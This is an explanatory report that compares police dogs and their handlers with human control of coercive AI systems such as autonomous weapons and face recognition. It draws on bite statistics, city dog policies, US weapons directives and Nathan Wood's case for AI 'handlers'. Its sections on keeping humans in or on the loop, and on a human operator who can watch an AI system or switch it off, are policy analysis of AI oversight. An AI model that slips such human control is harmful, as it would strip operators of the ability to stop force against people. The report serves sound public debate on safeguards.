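# What police dogs show about human control of AI systems that can harm people

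## How a police dog and its handler work, and what kinds of AI are compared with them

A police dog works for a law enforcement agency, usually with one officer, its handler, who trains, deploys and commands it and often keeps it at home between shifts. According to *The Queensland Police Dog Squad* (2007), by the Crime and Misconduct Commission, which oversaw police conduct in that Australian state, Belgium and Germany were formally training police dogs by the First World War, and the modern American practice began in the 1950s. Some police dogs only search for drugs or explosives, while patrol dogs learn to find and bite people. A deployment is a decision to send the dog to search for, follow or seize a person, whether or not it bites.

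Unlike other police tools of force, such as batons, patrol dogs act partly on their own. A dog that has left its handler chooses its route and its target, and may injure that person badly before the handler arrives. The record of police dogs is therefore evidence about how far a society can rely on a human handler to control an agent that uses force, a question that also arises for artificial intelligence.

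Some writers on military AI already make this comparison. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues for calling people who work with opaque AI systems (those whose inner workings they cannot follow) "handlers" instead of "users", like those who work with combat assault dogs or bomb-defusing dolphins. The paper also acknowledges that because people are used to dogs, the analogy could lead them to trust a machine more than they should.

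### One deployment, from the call to the report

In 2023, a car-theft pursuit in Los Angeles ended in a collision. The suspect, an 18-year-old man, ran off and hid in a ravine beneath a freeway overpass, and officers searched for him with a dog. The dog bit his left forearm, and he needed surgery. In its public summary, the Los Angeles Police Department wrote that the dog neared the man and "a contact occurred", without mentioning who decided on the bite. Following a deployment stage by stage shows where such a decision is made and how much of it is left to the dog.

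A police dog's deployment starts with a call, and the caller may get facts right or wrong. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in 2019, police responded to what they thought was a violent carjacking. The Marshall Project's *When Police Violence Is a Dog Bite* (2020) reports that a drunk man had driven off in a golf-cart taxi at 15 miles an hour, and that the taxi's driver had told the dispatcher the man was unarmed. An officer released a dog on him after he had put his hands up. People gather and pass on the information before the dog is involved, and the dog cannot correct their mistakes.

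The handler then decides whether the job suits a dog. Much of the published American advice comes from *Guidance on Policies and Practices for Patrol Canines* (2020), by the Police Executive Research Forum, a police think tank. The Forum advises handlers to weigh the severity of the offence, the danger the suspect poses, the presence of bystanders and the weather, and to consider other tactics first. Police in Washington, DC, use a checklist that includes finding out the suspect's age if possible, clearing innocent people from the area, and asking the property's owner whether anyone inside is a child, is deaf or speaks another language.

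Agencies also differ on which crimes justify using a dog. Seattle's police list nine felonies and two domestic-violence misdemeanours. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Special Enforcement Bureau Tactical Canine Deployment* policy normally allows a dog search for a person wanted only for car theft if deputies reasonably believe that the person is an adult and drove a confirmed stolen car. Deputies should not ordinarily use a dog to look for a known passenger.

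The officer then warns the person in hiding. The Forum recommends at least one audible announcement, with ample time to surrender. Nashville's officers announce that a dog will find the person and may bite. In Prince George's County, Maryland, officers play a recording in English and Spanish through the patrol car's loudspeaker. The officer decides how to warn and how long to wait. Many deployments can end at this point, without the dog doing anything, if the person decides to come out.

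If nobody comes out, the handler decides whether to keep the dog on its lead or let it go. The Forum advises handlers to be sure, before they unclip the lead, that they would be justified in using force on the person. This is a sensible time for the test because unclipping the lead is the last step the handler fully controls. Once off the lead, the dog can work far ahead, which keeps the handler safer but means they see less.

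The dog makes most of the choices during a search. On a track it follows human scent at a run, and in a building it works through the rooms. It picks the direction and, in practice, the person. Washington's police tell officers on the perimeter to stand still if they meet a dog team, because running may cause the dog to fix on them. This suggests that a patrol dog can't reliably tell an officer from a burglar.

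A dog's training determines what it does when it finds someone. If it bites, the handler decides when the bite should end, but the dog may not obey at once. The Forum advises handlers to remove the dog, by voice or by hand, as soon as the person is under control and no longer a threat. The person's movements complicate this. Ann Schiavone, a law professor at Duquesne University, told The Marshall Project that people find it very hard to keep still during a bite, and that the more they move, the more the dog bites. An officer can easily mistake the thrashing for resistance.

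After the release, people make every decision again. The handler secures the dog while another officer takes charge of the suspect, and someone arranges medical care. The Forum recommends that agencies record every deployment, search, surrender, contact and bite, and that a supervisor who knows dog work review each contact or bite. But the record begins with the handler's own report, and handlers differ in what they report. In Queensland, the Crime and Misconduct Commission found one handler who seemed to file a report for any physical contact, while others filed one only for a bite.

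### Bite and hold, find and bark, release and recall

Trainers teach a patrol dog one of two main responses to finding a person. In bite and hold, the dog bites whoever it finds, even if that person is asleep under a tarpaulin, and holds on until the handler releases it. In find and bark, the dog guards the person and barks, and it bites only on command or if the person attacks or flees, so someone who stays still should not be hurt.

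Bite and hold is the more common method in the United States and Canada, while European forces favour find and bark. The Commission cites a 2003 estimate by the criminologist Charles Mesloh that about 60 per cent of American agencies used bite and hold. Queensland's dog squad told the Commission that it taught neither method. Its dogs learned to bark at a suspect in an inaccessible place, such as a cupboard, but otherwise learned no set response to finding one. To pass its assessment, a dog had to find a person at the end of a track without biting.

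American handlers often object to find and bark because they think it lets the dog decide whether to bite. John Peters, a lawyer who runs seminars for police dog units, told the Spokane newspaper Inlander that a dog that wants to bite will learn to bump or lunge at people until they move. Paul Gorman, a Spokane handler, said, "You can't ever let a dog make a decision." The Police Executive Research Forum similarly warns that the method weakens the handler's accountability.

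The objection is strong, but it proves less than it seems to. A bite-and-hold dog does not judge the person in front of it because the handler has already decided, when releasing the dog, that it may bite whoever it finds. This is real control if the handler can see that person, but otherwise it amounts to approving a bite on a stranger. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether find and bark lowers injuries.

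Two commands are meant to limit the damage under either method. In a release, the handler orders the dog to let go of a bite. In Salt Lake City in 2020, a handler had to urge his dog to let go of Jeffery Ryans after police had handcuffed him. In a recall, the handler calls the dog back before it bites, for example when a suspect steps out from behind a wall with his hands raised while the dog is still running at him. Recall is the more valuable of the two because it can prevent the injury. It is also harder for the handler, who must notice the change and react before the dog reaches the suspect.

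### Bites on command and bites out of sight

In Ryans's case, a handler ordered a dog to bite a person in plain view, and the dog obeyed. Police answering a 911 call about a man violating a protective order found Ryans smoking in the backyard of a house. He wrongly believed the order had lapsed, and his estranged wife had invited him. Undark's *Police Say Dogs Help Solve Crimes. Little Evidence Supports That* (2023) describes body camera footage of the officer commanding the dog to attack as Ryans dropped to the ground. The US Department of Justice found a similar case in Louisville, Kentucky, according to the Stanford Center for Racial Justice. An officer there ordered his dog to bite a 14-year-old boy who was lying face down in the grass, and the dog did.

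A bite during a search is different, because a handler who sends a dog after someone out of sight accepts in advance that it may bite, without choosing when and perhaps without knowing whom it will injure. In July 2018, a caller in Montgomery, Alabama, reported a burglary at a nearly empty house with no electricity. A handler and his dog searched it in the middle of the night, and the dog found Joseph Pettaway, 51, and bit him in the groin. The handler took almost two minutes to pull the dog off, The Marshall Project reports, and Pettaway bled to death from a torn artery. His family says he was helping to repair the house and had permission to sleep there. The young man in the Los Angeles ravine was also hiding when the dog reached him.

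Some of these are unintended bites, meaning bites that the handler did not order or did not mean for that person. A bite on command reflects the handler's judgement and restraint. When the dog bites out of sight, even a careful, well-meaning handler can get a terrible result, which raises the question of whether anyone should leave that much of the decision to the dog. Better recall would not have helped Ryans, and a kinder handler might not have helped Pettaway. The distinction matters when interpreting bite totals, which usually combine the two kinds, but it is not on the Forum's list of things for agencies to record.

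### How often dogs bite, and how badly

The usual measure is the bite ratio, which is the number of apprehensions with a bite divided by the number of apprehensions in which the dog took part. In the Commission's example, a squad deploys its dogs 50 times, and 30 of those deployments end in an apprehension, three with a bite. The bite ratio is 3 divided by 30, or 10 per cent. Dividing by deployments instead would give 6 per cent for the same conduct.

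The choice of denominator can change the bite rate far more than that. For 2005–06 the Queensland police got a rate of 2.1 per cent by dividing their bite reports by all "handovers", which included finds of drugs and property as well as arrests in which the dog never left the vehicle. The Commission divided the reports by the number of people a dog had located and got 13.2 per cent. Individual squads ranged from no reported bites to 25.9 per cent. For comparison, the Commission cited American sources according to which courts expected fewer than 30 per cent of apprehensions to involve a bite, and thought a unit averaging 20 per cent or more should face review.

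Gatlin (2024), in *A One Health Approach to Public Safety*, reports that published bite ratios range from 14 to 44 per cent. Part of that spread may reflect different counting rules, since some agencies count a surrender to a barking or merely visible dog as an apprehension. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the dog was needed. A handler who sends a dog after many frightened shoplifters, most of whom give up at once, will have a low bite ratio.

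The United States keeps no national count of police dog bites. The most common estimate is about 3,600 emergency department visits a year for 2005–2013, according to Giving Compass's summary of an article from The Marshall Project. Criminal Legal News attributes the figure to a study in the *Journal of Forensic and Legal Medicine*, apparently *The demographics of dog bites due to K-9 (legal intervention)* (Loder and Meixner, 2019). The estimate is more than a decade old and leaves out anyone who did not go to an emergency department. It also can't be reliably converted into a rate per dog, because the US Police Canine Association's figure of about 15,000 police dogs includes animals that only look for drugs or missing children.

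The number of police dog bites varies so widely between cities that a national average would hide important differences. Criminal Legal News reports 220 bites in Indianapolis and more than 200 in Los Angeles, but only 24 in New York, a far larger city than either, and one in Chicago. New York limits its dogs to felony cases, and Chicago restricts their deployment. These policies may explain the lower numbers, but raw counts are not enough to show that they do.

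On severity, trainers and doctors give quite different accounts. Handlers and trainers told The Marshall Project that a proper bite lasts seconds and leaves puncture wounds. Clinical figures come from a jail-ward emergency department, where H. Range Hutson and colleagues reviewed about 700 patients with police dog injuries in a study published in 1997. Tanquary, Little and Morales-Torres (2019), in *Air of the Dog*, give the results:

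| Injury | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to blood vessels | 49 | 7.0% |
| Infection | 35 | 5.0% |
| Open fracture or broken bone surface | 28 | 4.0% |
| Nerve damage | 13 | 1.9% |

These figures cover only people who reached a hospital, so the rates for all bites are probably lower, but they still show that bites can cause much worse than puncture wounds. A 1998 study of the Los Angeles police, which the Commission cites, found that 37 per cent of the suspects bitten by the city's police dogs between June 1990 and July 1992 were admitted to hospital. The dog unit, with 13 to 15 handlers, caused more injuries that put people in hospital than all the city's other officers combined. Among the most severe outcomes, the National Police Accountability Project (2024) lists punctured tracheas, detached eye sockets and deaths.

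### Which AI systems resemble a patrol dog

This report compares police dogs with coercive AI systems, which choose some of their own steps and whose output can injure or restrain a person or lead to the person's detention. Armies and police forces already use versions of three kinds. Autonomous weapons select targets from sensor data and can attack them. Police robots and drones search for, follow or confront people, and some can carry a means of force. Identification and detection systems, such as face recognition and gunshot detectors, have no physical contact with anyone, but police use their output to send officers to a particular person or place.

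An AI system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person to approve each use of force or other serious step. One with a human "on the loop" acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person is distracted, confused or too slow, the first system doesn't act, while the second goes ahead and causes harm.

A handler who orders a dog onto a man in plain view is in the loop. Once the dog is loose in a dark building, the handler is at best on the loop, and only while he can tell what the dog is doing and it obeys him. Face recognition looks safer under this scheme because an officer still has to make the arrest. It resembles a tracking dog that leads its handler to a door. In both cases a person makes the final decision, but he may or may not check the lead before acting on it.

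### Three positions

People who accept that patrol dogs can do serious harm disagree about the remedy, and their answers also apply to machines. One answer is to rely on the handler, which means choosing and training the right person, teaming that person closely with one dog or machine, and trusting the resulting judgement in the field. This answer is the closest to the position of *AI, Trust, and Teaming*.

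Another safeguard is to restrict the handler, with written limits on deployment, supervisors who must approve it and reviewers who check it afterwards. In a 2026 study, for example, the City of Grand Rapids, Michigan's oversight office recommended limiting dog apprehensions to violent felonies, requiring a supervisor's approval before deployments that risk a bite, and publishing data on bites and injuries.

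The last option is to stop using such agents against people. Its supporters argue that neither training nor supervision makes the harm acceptable. The National Police Accountability Project wants police to stop using dogs. Christy Lopez, who worked on policing at the Department of Justice, told The Marshall Project that after seeing the practice in Ferguson, Missouri, she thought it should end rather than be reformed.

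The disagreement comes down to questions of fact more often than its tone suggests:

- Can the handler stop the agent in time? If not, trust in the handler's judgement is beside the point once the agent is moving.
- Does the pair act against the right person? A handler may control the agent perfectly and still send it after somebody who has done nothing.
- Do handlers use force with restraint when the choice is theirs? The case for relying on them needs a yes; the case for binding them assumes that the answer is often no.
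- Do supervisors, investigators and courts catch bad handling? Rules that nobody enforces leave the handler as free as before.
- Which policy changes have reduced injuries? If some have, abolition has a serious rival.
- How much of this holds for a machine, which may act faster than a dog, in many places at once, and without a handler who has lived with it for years?

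## The case for relying on a trained handler

Police officers and soldiers who work with dogs generally believe that someone who knows a dog well can take responsibility for what it does. The philosopher Nathan Wood extends this idea to machines in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He writes mostly about war, where decisions are quick and mistakes can kill people. He envisions a handler who has worked with an AI system since its training, decides when it is safe to use, and takes responsibility for the result.

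### Why Wood wants handlers instead of users

Wood argues that nobody can use an opaque AI system the way they use a hammer. He adopts a definition of AI as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system will sometimes surprise the person in charge of it, who may have no way to find out why. Treating it as a simple tool is therefore risky and, in his view, possibly negligent. Wood doesn't think today's systems are full agents, but he wants people to treat them as partners because someone who expects independent behaviour will take more care.

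One common answer to opacity is explainable AI, software that produces explanations of its outputs. Wood thinks this helps less than its supporters hope, because the explanations can be as opaque as the system itself and are useful only to someone who already trusts them. A soldier in combat may also have no time to read them.

He puts more weight on familiarity. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders come to feel that something is wrong with a machine they use every day before they can say what it is. People also trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. If trust worked this way for machines, a handler would need to know which situations were likely to make a system go wrong, but not how it reached its output.

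Wood thinks that knowledge comes from sharing the training. A person who buys a trained dog can't expect it to listen to them, because they have no authority over it and no experience with it. Someone who was there while the dog learned has seen its mistakes, what caused them and how the trainers corrected them. Likewise, the handler of an AI system who had watched it fail in training would recognise the conditions for failure in the field, and would know to distrust it in settings its training hadn't covered.

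The last step in Wood's argument concerns blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family that it classified as soldiers. Its programmers could not have foreseen the strike, the officer who launched the weapon did not choose the target, and a machine cannot bear guilt. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a partly autonomous agent came between the decision and the result. Wood replies that a dog handler's job includes allowing for the dog's mistakes before taking off its muzzle, so the handler is responsible for them. Giving each AI system a handler would make a known person responsible for its mistakes in the same way.

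Wood defends relying on handlers only for systems that mostly work, because he assumes that the laws of war already exclude any weapon so erratic that soldiers can't control its effects. He doesn't suggest that a good handler could make a bad system acceptable.

### Four kinds of trust

Whether a system "mostly works" depends on what people want from it. Wood uses a scheme from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust and found four groups of meanings. Someone who trusts a person or a machine may think it capable (it can do the task), reliable (it does the task consistently, under varied conditions), sincere, or ethical. Malle and Ullman call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust.

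A system can be capable and reliable without being ethical. In Wood's example, a targeting system finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them every time, but takes no account of civilians nearby, so it would be disastrous in a town. A system with safeguards that often stop it from striking would be less reliable at striking but more ethical. Trust also depends on the mission, so peacekeepers might distrust the same lethal drone that an army at war finds trustworthy.

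The scheme is useful for police dogs because handlers often praise a dog for its performance. A dog that finds every hidden person, in rain or amid gunfire, is capable and reliable. That doesn't show it would spare a frightened teenager, and a bite-and-hold dog isn't trained to, so any restraint has to come from the handler. Wood thinks enough testing could justify trust in an opaque machine's capability, reliability and even its ethics, if it always held back when a target was unclear. He is less sure about sincerity, which he thinks a dog can show its handler but a machine might only imitate.

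### What the handler would have to do

Wood makes recommendations for a system from design to repair. At the design stage, he asks for information that handlers can understand and processes they can check for errors in advance. Future handlers should be present throughout training, learn what data the system trains on, and try to trick or break the system, since someone who has never seen a system fail has little basis for judging when it will.

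In the field, an officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler has to judge whether using it would be lawful in that situation. The handler must halt a strike that would put too many civilians at risk. Wood expects experienced handlers to rely partly on gut feeling, which is faster than checking data. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining.

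Few people now working with AI would meet this standard. A detective who receives a face-recognition match from a commercial system has normally never seen the system trained and couldn't say which kinds of photograph cause errors. In Wood's terms, the detective is only a user. Wood's argument depends on what the person in the process knows and can stop, so having someone there is not enough. He presents the approach as a sketch and offers no trial in which handlers did better than ordinary users, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, including from dogs.

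### Elephants, mahouts and the law of dangerous animals

In *War Elephants* (2024), Feldman, Dant and Dreany, who work for a defence contractor and for the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, argue that armies have long managed dangerous, partly independent animals by giving them to specialists. Their main example is the mahout, who steered a war elephant and lived alongside it. They write that Pyrrhus of Epirus separated steering from fighting by having the mahout manage the elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back.

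They want the same division for AI weapons. Specialist operators would watch how the AI was behaving and could switch to a different model or turn it off, while other soldiers directed the fight. This plan relies more on a varied team than Wood's does, and less on one close partnership. It is awkward that the human handler would be absent when the danger is greatest. If an enemy jams the radio link, a second AI system, which has learned by shadowing the human operators, takes over as a "mechanical mahout". A simpler program with fixed rules could then withdraw the weapons if they had gone too long without human supervision.

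The elephant stories are mixed evidence. In 1023, saboteurs drugged the elephants of Mahmud of Ghazni, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Their mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. But at Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. After losing the siege, the besieging commander housed his elephants with pigs. When Alexander's army hemmed in the elephants of King Darius in 331 BC, the animals lost their mahouts and lashed out at their own side. Feldman and colleagues take these accounts from one popular history, and nobody can derive a failure rate from them. They do suggest that handlers help most with problems they have met before.

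*War Elephants* also cites scienter (Latin for "knowingly"), an old legal principle that holds an owner or handler responsible when an animal known to be dangerous injures someone. Feldman and colleagues see this as a sign that people have understood for centuries how to control dangerous animals.

Under the traditional common-law rule of scienter, the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous has to pay for the harm it does even after taking every reasonable care, partly because careful control sometimes fails. The rule therefore settles who should compensate the victim, which is a real part of the responsibility gap, but it does not show that anyone could have prevented the injury. Liability also depends on what the keeper knew. A dog's handler usually knows the most about its temper, whereas the company that built an AI system may know of faults that it has never mentioned to the person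 in the field.

### What dog handlers say for themselves

Police handlers make a more practical case, beginning with judgement at the scene. An officer may notice a suspect's empty hands, a child behind a fence or an unreported exit, and no policy writer can list all such details in advance. The officer may also have only seconds to decide. If a supervisor has to approve every release of a dog, a suspect may reach a busy road or somebody else's house first.

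Handlers also point out that, unlike a bullet, a dog may still obey a command to come back or let go after it is sent. A dog can go first into a dark building where an armed man may be hiding. This may save a life, perhaps the suspect's, because an officer doesn't have to meet him in a doorway and decide whether to shoot.

The comparison is fair when the likely alternative is a shooting. It is much weaker for an unarmed man like the one in the Scottsdale golf cart, or for someone wanted only for car theft, because officers could realistically wait, talk or make an arrest by hand. The comparison also depends on dogs obeying, which is in doubt after cases like Joseph Pettaway's, where the dog failed to let go.

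A patrol dog and its handler usually qualify as a pair. Bodies such as the US Police Canine Association test them on obedience, searching and controlled biting, and a handler who takes on a new dog has to qualify with it. This resembles what Wood wants for AI, and most operators of police technology go through less. But a certificate records what a pair did on one day, usually with a padded decoy who was expecting the bite. By Wood's own reasoning, good behaviour in that setting is limited evidence of how the pair will behave in a stranger's dark basement.

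Handlers and Wood also mean different things by control. Paul Gorman, the Spokane handler who said that a dog must never make a decision, meant command, in which the officer decides and the dog obeys. Wood accepts that the agent will make some choices alone, and asks the handler to predict them well enough to know when to hold it back. Command is stronger, but it needs a handler who can see what is happening. The handler can rely only on prediction when a dog is out of sight or a weapon is acting faster than a person can react.

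### Human judgement in American weapons policy

US rules for autonomous weapons reflect a similar trust in trained people. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates its first version to November 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

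Several of its provisions would suit a dog unit. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for more input. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Department of Defense also says personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Wood notes that the directive doesn't explain how they should gain it, and offers his approach as one way.

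Besides relying on operators, the policy requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 text allows weapons to select and attack incoming threats to a base or ship while an operator only supervises, and it exempts these weapons from the senior review. It therefore doesn't support a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

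Allies use other words for much the same aim. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, British defence policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British doctrine for "meaningful human control". People dispute what the second phrase means, but it generally means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to decide on a use of force. That requires more than judgement, because an operator with excellent judgement may not have time to use it.

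In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the American directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new text.

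Some members of Congress fear that a quick rewrite will weaken the operator's position. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

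There is some reason to worry about practice as well as wording. In October a congressional watchdog reported that, by officials' own account, Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). On the other hand, the Pentagon may be starting to treat work with these machines as a profession. Vincent obtained a November memo on its planned Autonomous Warfare Command that calls for career fields in robotics (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). That could produce people with years of experience on such systems, but the command aims to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, which fits poorly with one handler who has known one system since its training.

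Trust in the operator can also become a reason to remove other safeguards. The statement in NOTUS places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If that is right, a supplier's limits may look unnecessary. The Pentagon has pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Wood's argument doesn't require removing safeguards, because a handler can be responsible for a system with built-in limits, just as an officer can be responsible for a dog on a lead.

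### Confidence without knowledge, and blame without control

Familiarity may make handlers more confident in their predictions without making those predictions accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners' trust in their pets doesn't translate directly into predicting what the pets will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. The concession matters because his argument depends on accurate prediction, and the pet owner is his main example of familiarity.

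People learn to predict from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. A handler learns little from a hundred uneventful searches about how the dog will behave when somebody steps out with raised hands while it is running at them. If the dog then bites a man in the dark, the handler may sincerely report that the man was resisting, and so learn nothing from the mistake. People who use machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Feldman and colleagues name excessive trust as a concern for military AI, and they recommend a more varied team of operators rather than a closer bond.

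Wood's best answer is that handlers should try to break the system during training, so that they see failures that ordinary use would hide. This is good advice for dog units too, but it covers only the failures that somebody thinks to try. At Megara, for example, the attackers had not trained their war elephants to face burning pigs.

The other objection is that making a person responsible doesn't give that person control. Everyone knew who was handling the dog that killed Pettaway, but that did not get the dog off him any sooner. The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable and separately asks for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A handler who is accountable but can't control the system is mainly someone to blame, and blaming the handler may draw attention away from the people who built, bought or approved the system.

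Wood can reply that the handler always controls the decision to use the agent. Someone who releases a dog knowing that it may not let go has chosen to put another person at risk of injury, and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. This seems right, but only for handlers who know how often the agent fails and are free to refuse to use it. That excludes an operator who received the system last month and has orders to run it. The threat of blame can also make handlers more careful, but only if they expect someone to examine what they did.

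### What the record should look like if this is right

If trained handlers can control patrol dogs, the dogs should rarely bite without an order, because handlers will recognise the conditions in which their dogs bite unprompted and keep them on the lead. The dogs should let go promptly when ordered, whether they are biting a struggling stranger or a decoy in training. The people they bite should be those police were looking for, and very seldom residents, bystanders or other officers.

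Bites on people who have already surrendered should be the rarest, and they are an especially good test of the case for relying on handlers. Such a bite means the handler either could not stop the dog or chose not to, and the case depends on both being uncommon.

If a handler's skill prevents injuries, pairs with long experience together should also have fewer unintended bites than new pairs doing similar work, and agencies that train more should do better than those that train less. If injuries instead fall when an agency narrows the list of crimes for which it sends a dog, without changing its handlers or their training, the rule explains the drop. Supporters can blame any single bad case on a poorly chosen or poorly trained officer, and sometimes they will be right. That explanation becomes hard to believe if certified pairs in large, well-funded departments keep causing the same kinds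 of injury.

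## The case for binding handlers with rules and supervisors

Experts who helped prepare the Police Executive Research Forum's guidance said that when something goes wrong in a dog unit, the mistake is usually the handler's, not the dog's. The Forum's first remedy is to choose handlers carefully. People who favour rules think careful selection can't be enough, because a good officer can still mishear a radio call or get caught up in a chase. They want a system that keeps one officer's mistake from leading straight to a bite.

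No federal statute sets uniform rules for American police dogs. Departments write their own, often from a commercial template, and the results differ a great deal.

### Four cities' rules

In February 2026, a police dog in Grand Rapids knocked down and bit Da'Quain Johnson, and police then shot and killed him. The city commission asked for a review of the dog policy. The resulting report, the Grand Rapids Office of Oversight and Public Accountability's *Benchmarking Analysis and Review of GRPD's K9 Program Policy 6-8.1* (2026), compares the policy with those of nine other agencies and with national guidance. The office studied only written policies and made no finding on whether any handler had acted wrongly.

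The nine included Detroit, whose rules are in the Detroit Police Department's *Canine (K-9) Operations* (2022), and Worcester, Massachusetts. They also included West Covina, California, which the Grand Rapids police had themselves nominated.

| | Grand Rapids | Detroit | West Covina | Worcester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When a dog may seize someone** | Handler weighs severity, threat and resistance; not for a "non-serious" offence without danger | Handler weighs severity, threat and resistance | Serious offence, plus a threat, resistance or high-risk hiding place | Violent felony, or serious misdemeanour with immediate risk |
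| **Approval beforehand** | Not needed for most uses | For building searches likely to involve serious force, if a specialist supervisor is available | On-scene supervisor or watch commander, except in emergencies | None listed |
| **Warning** | Spoken; handler may omit it without a written reason | Three minutes to surrender; repeated on each floor | Two standard warnings, with a Spanish option | In the city's three most common languages |
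| **Protected groups** | None in the dog policy | Young people; some people who are intoxicated or mentally ill | People who are clearly elderly, clearly children or known to be pregnant | None listed |

### Limits on whom a dog may bite

Rules that require a serious enough offence and threat are meant to stop handlers from using a dog on someone who has done little or endangers nobody. American law already sets a minimum standard. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police force must be objectively reasonable, considering the severity of the crime, the threat and any resistance or flight. The Forum thinks departments should be more specific by naming the offences that justify using a dog. An officer who has just chased someone is in a poor position to judge how serious a theft was.

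The weakness of a list of offences is that officers apply it to what they believe has happened. In the Scottsdale golf-cart case, officers thought they were dealing with a violent carjacking, which would be on almost any list. A separate test of threat might have helped more, since the caller had said the man was unarmed.

Stanford Law School's *Canines Model Use of Force Policy* uses both tests, and requires more for an ordered bite than for a search. A handler may use a dog to search for someone with a warrant or probable cause for a listed offence, such as burglary or kidnapping. Before the handler orders a bite on a person in view, there must also be an imminent threat of harm, and the handler must have exhausted every safe and feasible alternative.

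Stanford's policy requires find and bark during a search, and the handler must make sure the dog doesn't touch the person. A bite out of sight is therefore a failure under this policy, while under bite and hold it is the expected result. The policy is a large change for most American units, and it relies on a training method that the Forum criticises.

Grand Rapids has a threshold too, but its policy doesn't define a "non-serious" offence. The City of Grand Rapids study points out that officers there may normally chase a car only for a violent felony, but if the driver runs when the chase ends, the dog policy adds no further test before a handler sends a dog after him.

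Rules for protected groups cover people who can't understand a warning, can't obey it or are especially easy to hurt. Grand Rapids shows why a general force policy may not be enough. If an officer there handcuffs a child under 13, a supervisor must be told and come to the scene, but the city's dog policy has no age limit.

Such protections can be narrower than they look. Under Detroit's directive, handlers should not use dogs to apprehend people who seem intoxicated or mentally ill "if no crime is involved", unless someone faces an immediate threat of death or serious injury. The Grand Rapids study omits the condition about crime, which makes Detroit's rule sound much broader. West Covina protects people who are "clearly" old or young, but a handler can't judge the age of someone who is out of sight. Fort Collins, Colorado, includes perceived age in a checklist before deployment, which at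 least prompts the handler to ask about it. But in a dark building, these rules protect people only if someone already knows who is inside.

Rules are more useful when the handler can see the person. Stanford's policy forbids using a dog on anyone who is handcuffed or obeying commands. That seems to cover the 14-year-old in Louisville who, according to the Stanford Center for Racial Justice, was pleading for help when the officer ordered at least seven bites without warning. Preventing those bites required no supervisor or new technology, only that the handler follow the rule or another officer make him stop.

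### Approval, warnings and leads

Requiring a supervisor's approval is meant to catch a wrong fact, or a judgement distorted by excitement, before the handler releases the dog. Even a supervisor who can see no more of the suspect than the handler can ask what crime the person may have committed, who else might be inside and what officers have already tried. In Scottsdale, someone asking those questions might have learned what the caller had told the dispatcher.

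Few agencies require handlers to get a supervisor's approval before deploying a dog. The Grand Rapids study identifies a clear approval rule only in West Covina and Detroit, and Detroit's depends on a specialist supervisor being available. In Kent County and Traverse City, both in Michigan, a supervisor can forbid a deployment but the handler doesn't have to ask. Stanford's policy allows searches for a list of suspected offences, and a supervisor can approve a search for other offences when the handler reasonably believes that the person is armed or an imminent threat.

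The city's study cites the Forum in support of prior approval, but the cited recommendation is about reviewing contacts and bites afterwards. National backing for prior approval is therefore weaker than the study suggests.

Warnings are for people who would come out if they knew about the dog, including people who don't know that police are looking for anyone. Detroit's officers must announce that the suspect has three minutes to surrender and that the dog might injure them. They repeat the warning on every floor, because someone asleep upstairs may not hear a shout at the front door. If they reasonably believe the suspect speaks another language, they should call for an available officer who speaks it.

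Even a loud, repeated warning fails if the person is deaf. Grand Rapids has a separate policy on deaf people, which cautions officers that silence may mean hearing loss rather than defiance. The city's dog policy relies on spoken warnings and doesn't mention this caution, so a handler could mistake a deaf person's silence for refusal.

A lead limits the harm a mistake can do, because the handler stays close enough to see the person and pull the dog back. Worcester requires one for all searches unless the handler gives a specific safety reason for letting the dog loose. Stanford's policy discourages searches of homes and requires a short lead there unless the handler determines that no residents are inside. Detroit bans dog searches of homes except in extraordinary circumstances, and asks for special caution in abandoned buildings because homeless people may be sleeping there. The house in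 Montgomery where a dog fatally bit Joseph Pettaway resembled the abandoned buildings that Detroit's policy covers.

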